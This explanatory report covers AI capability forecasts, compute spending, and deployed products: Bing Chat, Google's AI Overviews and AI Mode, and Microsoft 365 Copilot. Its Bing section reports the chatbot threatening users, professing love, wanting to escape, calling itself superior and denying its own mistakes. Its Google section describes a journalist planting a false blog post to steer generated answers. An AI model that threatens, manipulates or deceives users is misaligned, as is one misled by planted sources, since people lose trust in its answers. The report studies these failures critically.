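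The index also doesn't measure how much work a model can do. The scale has no natural zero, so a score of 160 doesn't mean twice the ability of 80. If the trend continued to the end of 2030, the record would rise by about another 60 points, three times the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Nobody knows which jobs such a model could do. Benchmarks favour short tasks with clear answers, while office work also involves vague instructions, missing files and colleagues who disagree. Developers can also train models specifically for well-known tests.

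Compute is also an uncertain guide to individual scores. *AI in 2030* cites an analysis in which training compute explained about 45% of the variation between models on the GPQA science questions. Epoch AI therefore uses benchmark trends to estimate a minimum level of capability for 2030, such as writing complex scientific software from a plain-language description. It does not use them to predict when AI will match skilled people at every cognitive task.

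### Why forecasters disagree

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project are among those who expect fast progress. They rely partly on tests by METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimate that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. They also expect AI systems to do more and more AI research themselves, which would speed up progress further.

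The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects much slower change. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in 2050, and forecasters with strong track records expected it in 2047, both assuming it arrives before 2100. Part of the gap comes from the panel's definition, which requires a system to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, far more than completing long programming tasks. The institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert underestimates progress.

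The philosopher Toby Ord expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he used OpenAI's charts to argue that reinforcement learning has poor returns, because a developer would need about 10,000 times as much of it to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. Better training methods could change that ratio.

The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* similarly argues from limits on supply that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, just as natural text runs out. Repeating the progress of the six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years. It also suggests that reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities a model already gained in pretraining, in which case it could not replace the missing text.

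An Epoch AI analysis by You gives a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so their compute can grow faster than the world's total if they take a larger share of it. If their compute quadruples every year while the total triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total.

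Keeping up fourfold growth would then require spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, even with better chips. Starting from the $1 trillion that You assumes for 2027, annual spending would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, or roughly 8% of today's world output. He thinks this would be possible only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Without that speed-up, he still doesn't expect progress to stop, because companies would keep adding chips and improving their methods.

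The forecasters therefore disagree mainly about whether revenue from AI will start to fund its growth, or AI will start to speed up AI research, before the leading companies reach the limits of their expansion.

### Who can pay for it

*AI in 2030* estimates that the hardware for a training run of about 10²⁹ FLOP would cost around $200 billion. Alphabet plans to spend about that much on capital investment in 2026 ($195 to $205 billion). One of the largest technology companies could therefore pay for such a cluster over several years, although the October 2026 results show that AI already takes much of their cash.

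Google's parent, Alphabet, spent a record $51.4 billion on capital equipment from July to September, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026). Its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was minus $9.1 billion. In the previous quarter it was minus $5.9 billion, which CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reported was the first negative figure in Alphabet's 22 years as a public company.

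IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) notes that a $5.2 billion payment for an old European fine reduced Alphabet's free cash flow. Without the payment, it would still have been about minus $3.9 billion. Alphabet can afford this for some time, since it held $265 billion in cash and securities, enough for about seven years at the reported rate, and its cloud revenue had doubled. But it plans to spend significantly more in 2027, and its shares fell by about 10% after the announcement, so investors may force it to slow its spending long before it runs out of money.

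Microsoft is in a stronger position. In the same quarter it spent $45.2 billion, up about 30%, and still had $18.6 billion in free cash flow (Martin, 2026, *Microsoft's profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*). It lowered its 2026 spending forecast from about $175 billion to $170 billion, mainly because some rented data centres were late, but it expects spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027.

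AI developers have also made commitments that will be hard to reverse. Anthropic has promised to buy at least $389.9 billion of computing from suppliers including Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, according to Herrera (2026), *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so the commitment equals about ten years of spending at that rate. Anthropic must pay Microsoft's share, $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the computing. Rapid revenue growth has made such promises possible. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026.

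These contracts make further growth likely for the next few years, and a run of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 looks financially possible. Continued fourfold growth is much less certain. You's calculation requires spending to more than double every year, but Microsoft's rose by 30%. Alphabet's more than doubled, but to do this the company had to spend more cash than it brought in.

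## Bing Chat: a GPT-4 model in a search engine in 2023

Spending on that scale pays off only if people use the models. Microsoft's first mass-market product with GPT-4 was its search engine, Bing. On 7 February 2023, five weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft launched a new Bing with a chatbot that ran on an early version of the model. Ten days later it limited conversations to five questions, because the chatbot had made threats and declarations of love in longer ones.

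### What Microsoft launched

At launch, Microsoft (2023) estimated that people make 10 billion search queries a day and that half go unanswered, because many questions are too complex for a list of links. The new Bing kept the links and added a written answer beside them, a chat window for follow-up questions and a tool for drafting text such as emails. Microsoft also built chat and drafting into its Edge browser. At first, the new Bing was available only on desktop computers and only to people from a waiting list, though everyone else could try sample queries.

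Microsoft said only that the chatbot ran on a "next-generation" OpenAI model, more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search. Many people assumed this was GPT-4. On 14 March, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi confirmed that the preview had used an early version of the model all along, GeekWire reported.

*Building the New Bing*, by Microsoft's head of search, Jordi Ribas, explains the design. OpenAI shared the model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022. The model's training text ended at a certain date, so it could not answer questions about later events on its own. Microsoft therefore connected it to Bing's index of the web through a system called Prometheus.

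When a user asked a question, a component called the Orchestrator used the model and Bing to generate internal search queries that took the conversation so far into account. The model wrote its answer from the search results. Prometheus then added citations to individual sentences and, where relevant, Bing panels such as weather or share prices. One of Microsoft's sample questions was whether a particular IKEA sofa would fit into a 2019 Honda Odyssey. No single web page is likely to answer that, but the model can compare the sofa's dimensions from one query with the space in the car from another.

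This made each answer expensive. In August 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, said that by Microsoft's own measurements Bing Chat outperformed GPT-4 alone. But Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft* (2023) reports that he called the version Microsoft offered to other companies "pretty pricey", because it needed several model calls as well as searches. Only a few companies had used it.

### Errors in the launch demonstration

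Bing Chat's first failures were in Microsoft's demonstration of it. Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher, checked the answers and found that some were incomplete, some had confusing sources and some were wrong, including financial figures from an earnings report by the clothing company Gap, according to Gordon (2023). At about the same time, a single mistake in Google's demonstration of its own chatbot cut Google's market value by billions of dollars.

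The Gap errors are revealing because grounding should work well on such a task. The model did not need to remember the correct figures, which were in a published document. But a language model can still write a plausible wrong number if the passage it receives omits the right one, or if the model confuses two similar figures. Microsoft seems to have considered missing text at least part of the problem. *The new Bing & Edge*, its post about the first week, announced plans to send the model four times as much retrieved data for questions about things like financial figures. The post also acknowledged trouble with very recent information, such as live sports scores.

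In the same post, Microsoft reported that 71% of users had given the new Bing's AI-written answers a "thumbs up". This is weak evidence that the answers were accurate, because a user who does not open the cited source cannot tell when a plausible figure is wrong.

### Long conversations and "Sydney"

Within days of getting access, testers were publishing much stranger replies. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, had a long conversation in which the chatbot wrote that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. Fortune (2023) reported that it also claimed he was unhappily married. Willison's *Bing* (2023) took its headline from another reply: "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* describes a conversation in which the chatbot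 insisted that it wanted to be human. A GeekWire reporter saw the chatbot make complex inferences and do research without prompting, but also make basic mistakes and deny them.

Microsoft wrote that the problem appeared in sessions of 15 or more questions, and gave two causes. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and it sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. Both explanations fit how a language model works. The software adds each message and reply to the text that the model continues, so after an hour of argument the most probable continuation is more argument. *Items tagged bing* (Willison, 2023) reproduces a passage that compares such a conversation to a hall of mirrors, in which the chatbot reflects the user back.

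On 17 February, Microsoft capped chats at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the earlier conversation so that it could no longer influence the replies. Microsoft had located the problem at 15 turns, three times the new session limit.

To justify the cap, Microsoft wrote that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The second figure is a poor guide to how many people the cap would interrupt, since 50 messages are 25 turns if questions and replies count separately. Microsoft soon raised the limit to six turns and planned further increases. It also let users choose between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" replies.

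The cap removed the long, hostile context that had produced the worst replies, but it also prevented some useful long conversations. It did not change how the model responded to provocation.

### What the model's size could explain

GPT-4's reported size of 1.8 trillion parameters, which OpenAI has never confirmed, explains little about either failure. A larger model remembers more rare facts, but getting Gap's quarterly results right depended on retrieval and careful reading. Microsoft addressed the long conversations by changing the amount of context and the tone settings, and none of its announced remedies involved a larger or smaller model. Willison suspected that a hidden prompt controlled much of Bing's behaviour, and a developer can rewrite a prompt without changing the parameters.

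Post-training may matter more than size. Microsoft described its model as an early version of GPT-4, so it may have been as large as the model OpenAI released in March but less thoroughly trained to stay calm when a user was hostile. Neither company has published enough to show how much of this training Bing's version received.

The model's size could still have contributed indirectly. A more capable model can keep up a persona more convincingly, which probably made the Sydney conversations more disturbing than an older chatbot's. A larger model also costs more to run on each extra page of retrieved text, so the vendor has a reason to supply less of it.

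Microsoft also had its own, cheaper Turing models, which it used to rank results, complete queries and judge the relevance of advertisements. Peter Salin, the founder of the start-up Silo AI, suggested that a Turing model usually wrote the chatbot's first answer and that GPT-4 handled only the follow-up questions. That would have saved money and could have explained some early mistakes. But according to The Decoder, Ribas denied that first answers were generally worse. He thought inaccurate answers more often came from a lack of context in the user's first question.

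### The test in India

Microsoft received a warning before the launch. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India complained on a Microsoft forum about a rude new chat mode in Bing. In the replies that Willison quotes, the chatbot rejected the user's feedback and wrote, "I am perfect and superior. I am enlightened and transcendent."

In June 2024, a former OpenAI researcher accused Microsoft of skipping a safety review before testing in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board for such reviews. According to Microsoft, the companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a product.

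Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who now makes forecasts at the AI Futures Project, told Roose (2024) that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He said he had been told that Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. In his account, the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

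Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, first denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he confirmed that Bing had run "a small flight", meaning a trial on some of its users, in which some results came from an early form of GPT-4. He also confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed the trial beforehand, but said the board had approved it later. The NZ Herald's copy of the article has only the denial, so some readers may still believe that Microsoft disputes the story.

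Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but Microsoft, against its own interest, confirmed the central point. Shaw's statement does not cover the claim that the safety board failed to act on the reports. It also does not establish whether the complaint of 23 November concerned GPT-4, since Bing mixed the model's results with others.

OpenAI's directors may not have known about the trial. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that Altman did not tell them about it. He had also told them that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. A 2026 New Yorker article, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, says that after a meeting an OpenAI employee asked the director Tasha McCauley whether she knew about "the breach" in India, which Altman had not mentioned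 in many hours of briefings.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, discussed the model's trial when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company in May 2026. Courthouse News reported that she considered the model's trial an example of OpenAI failing to uphold its safety procedures. She did not think the model itself had posed a huge risk, but according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she thought the company needed to set strong precedents before models became more powerful. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about how OpenAI had changed since its founding, so the verdict does not settle whether the review process worked.

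### Review across two companies

The episode shows how hard it is to review a model when one company develops it and another releases it. OpenAI knew the model's weaknesses and, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Digital Trends summarises, warned Microsoft that it might give "inaccurate or bizarre" responses if released early. But Microsoft chose the release date. Only a few teams at Microsoft could examine the model's code and parameters, according to an agency report in Lokmat Times, so most staff had to judge it by its output.

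A joint safety board can combine the two kinds of knowledge, but only if the company running a trial reports it in advance. Approval afterward cannot protect the people who took part. The thresholds also have to cover small trials, because a model can misbehave with a few thousand users just as it can with millions.

Microsoft said in its defence that it had to test such a product in public. According to NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Mehdi told Axios, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab". Ribas wrote that his team had learned more from two weeks with real users than from several months in the lab. That is plausible, but Microsoft had already tested Bing on real users in India. The complaint from India described much the same behaviour, and Microsoft introduced the turn limit almost three months later, after journalists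 had published their conversations. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not initially disclosing the Indian tests or what it had learned from them.

### Bing's challenge to Google

Bass (2023) reported on launch day that Microsoft hoped to win users from Google by being first with conversational answers. *Microsoft packs Bing search engine, Edge browser with AI* (Dastin, 2023) described the company's ambition to retake the lead in consumer markets where it had fallen behind. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Adds AI To Bing Search Engine, Edge Browser* put Microsoft's share of search before the launch at only about a tenth.

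Winning users with GPT-4 would also have been expensive. If people make 10 billion queries a day, one percentage point of the market is 100 million queries. At OpenAI's original GPT-4 price of $60 per million output tokens, answering each query with 300 tokens would cost $1.8 million a day, or about $660 million a year. Processing retrieved text and calling the model repeatedly would add to that. Microsoft presumably paid far less than the public price, and many searches don't need a written answer, but a conventional results page doesn't require a model this large.

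Microsoft opened the chatbot to everyone in March 2023, Fortune reported. Google remained dominant in search and added generated answers of its own. In November 2023 Microsoft renamed Bing Chat Copilot, the name it also uses for its office assistant. The renamed chatbot kept the same basic design, in which a model writes its answer from Bing's search results.

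## Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode: generated answers for billions of searchers

Google reached far more people with generated search answers than Microsoft did with Bing Chat, because it added them to a search engine that billions already used. In May 2024 it announced AI Overviews, short summaries above the ordinary links, for everyone in the United States. AI Mode, which answers in a conversation, opened to all US users a year later. Both products run on Google's Gemini models.

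Within weeks of Google announcing AI Overviews, people were sharing wrong answers from it on social media. In a post titled *AI Overviews*, Google acknowledged "odd and erroneous overviews" but said many of the screenshots were fake.

### How Google composes an answer

For each search, Google's software decides whether to show an AI Overview, and it shows one more often for questions that ask for information than for other searches. Gemini writes the overview, a few sentences with links to sources, from pages that the ordinary search engine has found. If two people type the same question seconds apart, one may get a right answer and the other a wrong one, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article reprinted by the Miami Herald.

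AI Mode handles longer questions by splitting them up, which Google calls query fan-out. When Google launched AI Mode in Britain, it gave the example of a group of friends looking for things to do in Edinburgh that weekend who like food, music and places off the beaten track. Gemini breaks such a question into subtopics, perhaps restaurants, concerts on those two days and less touristy districts. AI Mode searches for all of them at once, and Gemini writes a single answer from the results. According to Search Engine Journal's *Query Fan-Out Technique in AI Mode*, the searches can also draw on live data such as product listings and share prices, and some AI Overviews use the same technique.

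In April 2026, Nick Fox, who runs Google's search and advertising products, said AI Mode could run hundreds of searches for one answer, PPC Land reported. More searches make the retrieved text more likely to contain the right fact, but they also give the model more text to process and more chances to confuse two sources.

### Why most searches get a fast model

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. If 43% of them show an AI Overview, as one tracker estimates, Google serves about 2.15 trillion overviews a year, or nearly 6 billion a day. At Mistral Large 4's public prices, an answer of 300 tokens based on 10,000 tokens of retrieved text costs about 0.76 cents, or $16 billion a year for all overviews. At GPT-6 Astra's prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, each answer would cost 11.5 cents and the total would be about $247 billion. That is nearly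 as much as Google earns from search advertising, which brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $253 billion a year at that rate.

Google's real costs are certainly lower. It runs its own models, public prices include the seller's margin, and Google may reuse answers to common questions or retrieve less text. But Google earns only about 5 cents from an average search, so even a few cents per answer would be hard to afford. Answers must also be fast, because people expect a results page almost at once.

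Google therefore uses different models for different questions. In November 2025 it said it would send the hardest ones to its most capable model "while continuing to use faster models for simpler tasks" (Search Engine Roundtable, 2025, *Gemini 3 Now Powering Google AI Mode For Some Queries, Automatically*). The default in AI Mode since 12 November 2026 has been Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a model built for speed, according to *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026). In AI Overviews, Hydrogen answers only the hardest questions, so even faster models presumably write most overviews. Paying subscribers can choose a stronger model in AI Mode. Google gave them Gemini 4 Carbon in November and Gemini 4 Neon in early December.

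Google does not publish the parameter counts of these models, and their speed is a poor guide to their total size.

The models also change quickly. AI Mode switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026 and to 3.7 Flash in August. Version 3.8 followed a couple of weeks later (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search AI Mode Using Gemini 3.8 Flash*). Hydrogen was at least the fourth default or standard model in six months. In November Google removed the model's name from the top of the AI Mode page, although an executive said the company was looking for a way to show subscribers which model they had selected (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header*). Most people therefore can't tell which model answered them, and any accuracy test describes a model that Google may already have replaced.

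### A billion users and 0.2% of visits

Google's Mohan (2026) wrote in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.* that AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users by May 2026, and that the number of queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch. The average AI Mode query was three times as long as an ordinary one. Google claims more than 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews, according to Thubron in *Google ordered to let publishers in UK opt out*.

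These are Google's own figures, and they measure different kinds of use. People see an AI Overview whenever Google decides to show one, but they have to open AI Mode. Google has made this very easy, since a follow-up question typed under an AI Overview now leads into AI Mode. A monthly user may have used the product only once that month.

In July 2026, the outside trackers Similarweb and Semrush estimated that AI Overviews appeared on about 43% and 48% of queries, respectively, up from 13–20% a year earlier, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026). The result depends on which queries a tracker includes. If AI Overviews appeared on 60% of informational queries and 20% of all others, a sample with 65% informational queries would give 46%, and one with 55% would give 42%. That four-point difference is nearly as large as the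 gap between the two trackers. The result also depends on whether a tracker counts a popular query once or every time someone types it.

Datos, a research company owned by Semrush, found that AI Mode accounted for 0.16% of desktop web visits in the United States and 0.21% in the EU and the UK in March 2026, PPC Land reported. These are shares of visits to all websites, including shops, email and video, so even a popular search feature gets a small percentage. All AI tools together, including ChatGPT, had less than 2% of visits by the same measure. The figures also exclude mobile phones, where about two thirds of searches take place.

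The Datos figures support Google's claim about growth. AI Mode's US share more than doubled in a quarter, from 0.06% in December 2025 to 0.16% in March 2026. But the figures are little help in estimating how many people use it.

### How often the answers are right

The most detailed public test of AI Overviews comes from Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, including one that checks claims against sources. At the New York Times's request, Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches using SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, in October 2025 and again in February 2026. Its software took a screenshot of each AI Overview, converted it to text and collected the passages that the overview linked to. One language model then judged whether the answer was correct, and another judged whether the linked passages supported every claim in it.

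| | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Share of correct answers without full support in the linked sources | 37% | 56% |
| Answers both correct and fully supported | about 54% | 39% |

Oumi published the 39%, and the 54% is calculated from the other two October figures. So the newer model gave more correct answers, but readers could confirm fewer of them by following the links.

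Retrieval seems to have helped a great deal. When Google tested Gemini 3 without search, 28% of its answers were wrong, about three times the error rate that Oumi measured for AI Overviews. The two tests differ, so the ratio is rough, but it suggests that a search engine can make up for much of what a model, even a small one, hasn't memorised. Even GPT-4.5 answered only 62.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory.

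Google still sometimes misreads the pages it retrieves. Asked when Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it linked to the organisation's list of members, which includes him, but answered that it had no record of his induction. In other cases the sources were poor. Google said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 instead of 1986, citing a Facebook page without the date, a vague travel blog and a Wikipedia article that contained both years.

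People can also plant false sources. Thomas Germain, a technology journalist, published a blog post that ranked him first in an invented hot-dog-eating contest. A day later, Google named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Google replied that most such examples involve searches nobody would really make, but the same method could promote a product or a self-declared expert.

Google objected to Oumi's test because SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble ordinary searches. The errors probably make little difference, since Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version differ by no more than about three points. The second objection is stronger. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that OpenAI selected questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the failure rate should be higher than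 for everyday questions. Oumi also did not test whether people would have found better answers through ordinary links.

The figures on support are less certain than those on correctness. Oumi looked only at the passages that Google linked to, so it may have missed evidence elsewhere on the same pages. It also checked its claim-checking model by hand on only 25 accurate overviews. It found no false alarms, but with a sample that small, the true rate could still be more than 10%.

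Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, converts the error rate into a daily number. He assumes 5 trillion searches a year, an AI Overview on half of them and 9% of overviews wrong:

5 × 10¹² × 0.5 × 0.09 / 365 ≈ 616 million wrong answers a day.

With Similarweb's 43%, the result is 530 million errors a day. The 9% error rate is the weakest assumption because it comes from deliberately difficult questions. Nobody outside Google knows the real rate for everyday overviews, but even 1% would mean about 59 million errors a day.

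In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists assess about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The study did not cover AI Overviews. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. These problems included misleading sourcing and missing context, so the 45% can't be compared with Oumi's 9%.

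Some errors are far more serious than a wrong date. Oumi cites a Guardian report that misleading health advice in AI Overviews put people at risk of harm. Reporters who look for harmful answers can show that such answers exist, but not how common they are. In 2026 Common Sense Media's *Google Search* assessed AI Overviews and AI Mode on accounts set up for children. It noted that Google's guidelines set higher standards for topics such as health, but that Google's family safety guidance and search content policy don't mention either product.

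### Do people still click?

Websites let Google copy their pages because Google sends them visitors. An answer above the links may make the visit unnecessary. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of searches without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in about 1% of the searches that had one.

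Google disputes that this has reduced traffic overall. Its head of search, Reid (2025), wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total clicks to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier and that slightly more of them came from people who stayed on the page, but she published no numbers. She also argued that some questions, such as the date of the next full moon, can be answered without a click. This is a fair criticism of the Pew comparison, because AI Overviews tend to appear on such questions, so part of the gap would exist without them.

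Both findings could be true. If an AI Overview halves the chance of a click, and all searches would otherwise produce the same number of clicks, then overviews on 20% of searches, the upper estimate for mid-2025, would cut total clicks by 10%. An 11% rise in searches would make up the loss. With overviews on 43% of searches, the rise would have to be about 27%. Google's claim of stable traffic is therefore much harder to extend to 2026, even though it reported the fastest growth in queries for five years that October.

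Newer data on search traffic to websites conflict. Datos found that the share of US desktop searches ending without a click fell from 24.5% in December 2025 to 22.4% in March 2026, while the share leading to an unpaid result rose from 42.0% to 44.9%. Both changes favor websites, but the data cover only three months and exclude mobile phones. Studies by the marketing firms Ahrefs and Seer Interactive found severe losses for websites on searches that show an AI Overview. Oumi cites a study in which visits to media sites fell by more than half between early 2024 and early 2026, though AI Overviews may not have caused all of the decline.

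The total number of clicks can also stay stable while particular sites, such as newspapers, lose many of theirs to others. Reid acknowledged that traffic was moving towards forums, videos and podcasts. In the Datos ranking of sites that Americans visit after a search, Reddit rose from third to second place in a year.

Growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 12% in the third. *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) reports that Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, named the lower earnings from AI Mode queries as one cause and exchange rates as the largest. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* argues that AI Mode is the only cause he gave that will grow as Google promotes the product, though its author runs a company that measures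 visibility in AI answers. The revenue figures cover advertising, so they can't show what publishers lost, but they do give Google another reason to keep the cost of each answer low.

It will get harder to tell why a site's search traffic changed. Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that Google is merging AI Overviews, AI Mode and ordinary search into one experience. Google also introduced Hydrogen two days into a core update, a broad change in how it ranks pages, so the owner of a site that lost visitors in mid-November can't easily tell which change was responsible.

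### ChatGPT search

ChatGPT can also search the web and write answers with links, or it can answer without searching. Its users have chosen to ask a chatbot, whereas Google's users mostly come for links and see a generated answer as well.

That difference gives Google far greater reach. In March 2026 it still had 94.3% of US desktop searches, and its US desktop users averaged 102.5 searches each that month. ChatGPT remained the most popular AI tool in the Datos data, but its share of US desktop users fell from 37% in September 2025 to about 35%. People may be using chatbots alongside Google more than in place of it.

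Publishers have more bargaining power with OpenAI and other chatbot companies than with Google, because they can block a chatbot's software without disappearing from Google's results. Until 2026, they had no comparable way to stay in those results while keeping their articles out of Google's generated answers. Some chatbot companies pay publishers for their articles. Google has largely avoided such agreements, according to the European Publishers Council's complaint, described in Greatreporter's *European Publishers Council files formal antitrust complaint against Google over AI Overviews* (2026).

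### What competition authorities have done

On 9 December 2025, the European Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation into whether Google used publishers' articles and YouTube videos for AI without fair payment or a real chance to refuse, and whether it denied rival developers the same access to YouTube. The Commission is using the EU's general competition rules; the AI Act and the Digital Services Act impose separate duties. Google said the case could stifle innovation in a highly competitive market. According to Jeffrey's *EU probes Google for "illegally" scraping the web*, the Commission has no deadline and can fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. At Alphabet's current revenue, that would be around $50 billion.

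Publishers have been adding evidence since then. The European Publishers Council filed its complaint in February 2026, arguing that its members had to accept AI use of their articles or lose visibility in search. Over the summer the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire, due on 28 August, about the opt-out Google had begun to offer (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*). The investigation was still open at the end of October, when five French publisher groups joined the case with evidence from Google's launch in France on 22 July (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). A French press association has separately asked the national competition authority to make Google pay.

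The United Kingdom has moved faster. In October 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA set rules for the company without first proving an abuse. On 3 June 2026 it ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews, similar features and the fine-tuning of AI models. Google must also credit publishers with clear links and report on its compliance every six months in the first year (Mann, 2026, *CMA imposes Google publisher AI opt-out*).

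Google has nine months, until early March 2027, to make all the changes, but the CMA expects important parts of the controls to reach publishers well before then. In June, Google began testing a switch that lets some British website owners opt out their whole site, and said it would later offer the switch worldwide. It also said opting out would not affect a site's ordinary ranking.

The right to leave may be worth little to a single publisher. If ten newspapers report the same election result and one opts out, Gemini can write the same overview from the other nine. The overview still appears above that newspaper's search result but no longer links to it. Threatening to opt out works only for publishers with information nobody else has, or for many publishers acting together. The CMA says the order will help publishers negotiate payment, but it has not required Google to pay. It may take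 further measures if publishers still don't get a fair exchange.

Turkey has addressed the terms of use more directly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* that an interim order of 8 October 2026 requires Google to let news sites leave AI Overviews and AI Mode while staying in search. The order also entitles news publishers to non-discriminatory terms that reflect the value of their content.

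## Microsoft 365 Copilot: language models in Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers from a company's own emails and files, whereas Bing Chat answered from the web. Microsoft began selling it to businesses in November 2023 for $30 per employee per month, on top of their office subscription. By July 2026 it had 30 million paid seats, about 7% of Microsoft's business subscribers. Two trials that assigned licences at random found that it saved roughly an hour a week per employee. Several public-sector trials that used surveys have reported much larger time savings.

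### One request, from the question to the document

A project manager might ask Copilot in Word for a one-page progress report on an office move, based on the team's mail and files. Whether Copilot can search them depends on the licence. Many business subscriptions include a free version, Copilot Chat, which can use the web and any files the employee uploads. Only the paid version can search the company's emails, chats, files and meetings through Microsoft Graph, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft 365 Copilot adoption is under 4.5% after 3 years* (2026).

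Copilot searches only the files a user has permission to open, so two colleagues can make the same request and get different reports. If the finance director hasn't shared the revised budget with one of them, Copilot writes that person's report from the old budget and doesn't indicate that a newer one exists.

The software then has to choose passages. If the team exchanged 400 emails of 250 tokens each, the mail alone comes to 100,000 tokens. If the software gives the model 10,000 tokens, nine tenths of the mail is left out of the prompt. Suppose an email from March gives the moving date as 1 June and a chat message from May changes it to 15 June. If the search finds only the email, the report will give the wrong date, even if the model summarises the email carefully.

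Copilot sends the passages and the request to a language model, which it now usually selects automatically, and puts the model's draft in the Word document. The project manager can edit the draft, ask for changes or delete it, so a mistake does little harm at this stage if the manager notices it.

### From drafting help to agents

For the first year or so, people used Copilot mostly to summarise and draft text. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tracked its use at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Employees used it most in Teams, where it could summarise a meeting or answer a question such as what people had discussed in the last ten minutes. Outlook came second, where it could summarise long email chains and draft replies. Fewer people used it in Word, and fewer still in Excel and PowerPoint.

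Microsoft later added agents, including Researcher and Analyst, which handle longer research and data tasks. Cowork, which Microsoft made generally available in June 2026, carries out a complex task from start to finish. For the office move, it might collect the removal companies' quotes, compare them in a spreadsheet, build slides for the board and draft an email to staff. ChannelNews' *Microsoft accélère le basculement de Copilot vers la facturation à l’usage* describes two more agents: Code, which builds small applications from a plain-language description, and Autopilot, which keeps working on a task over time.

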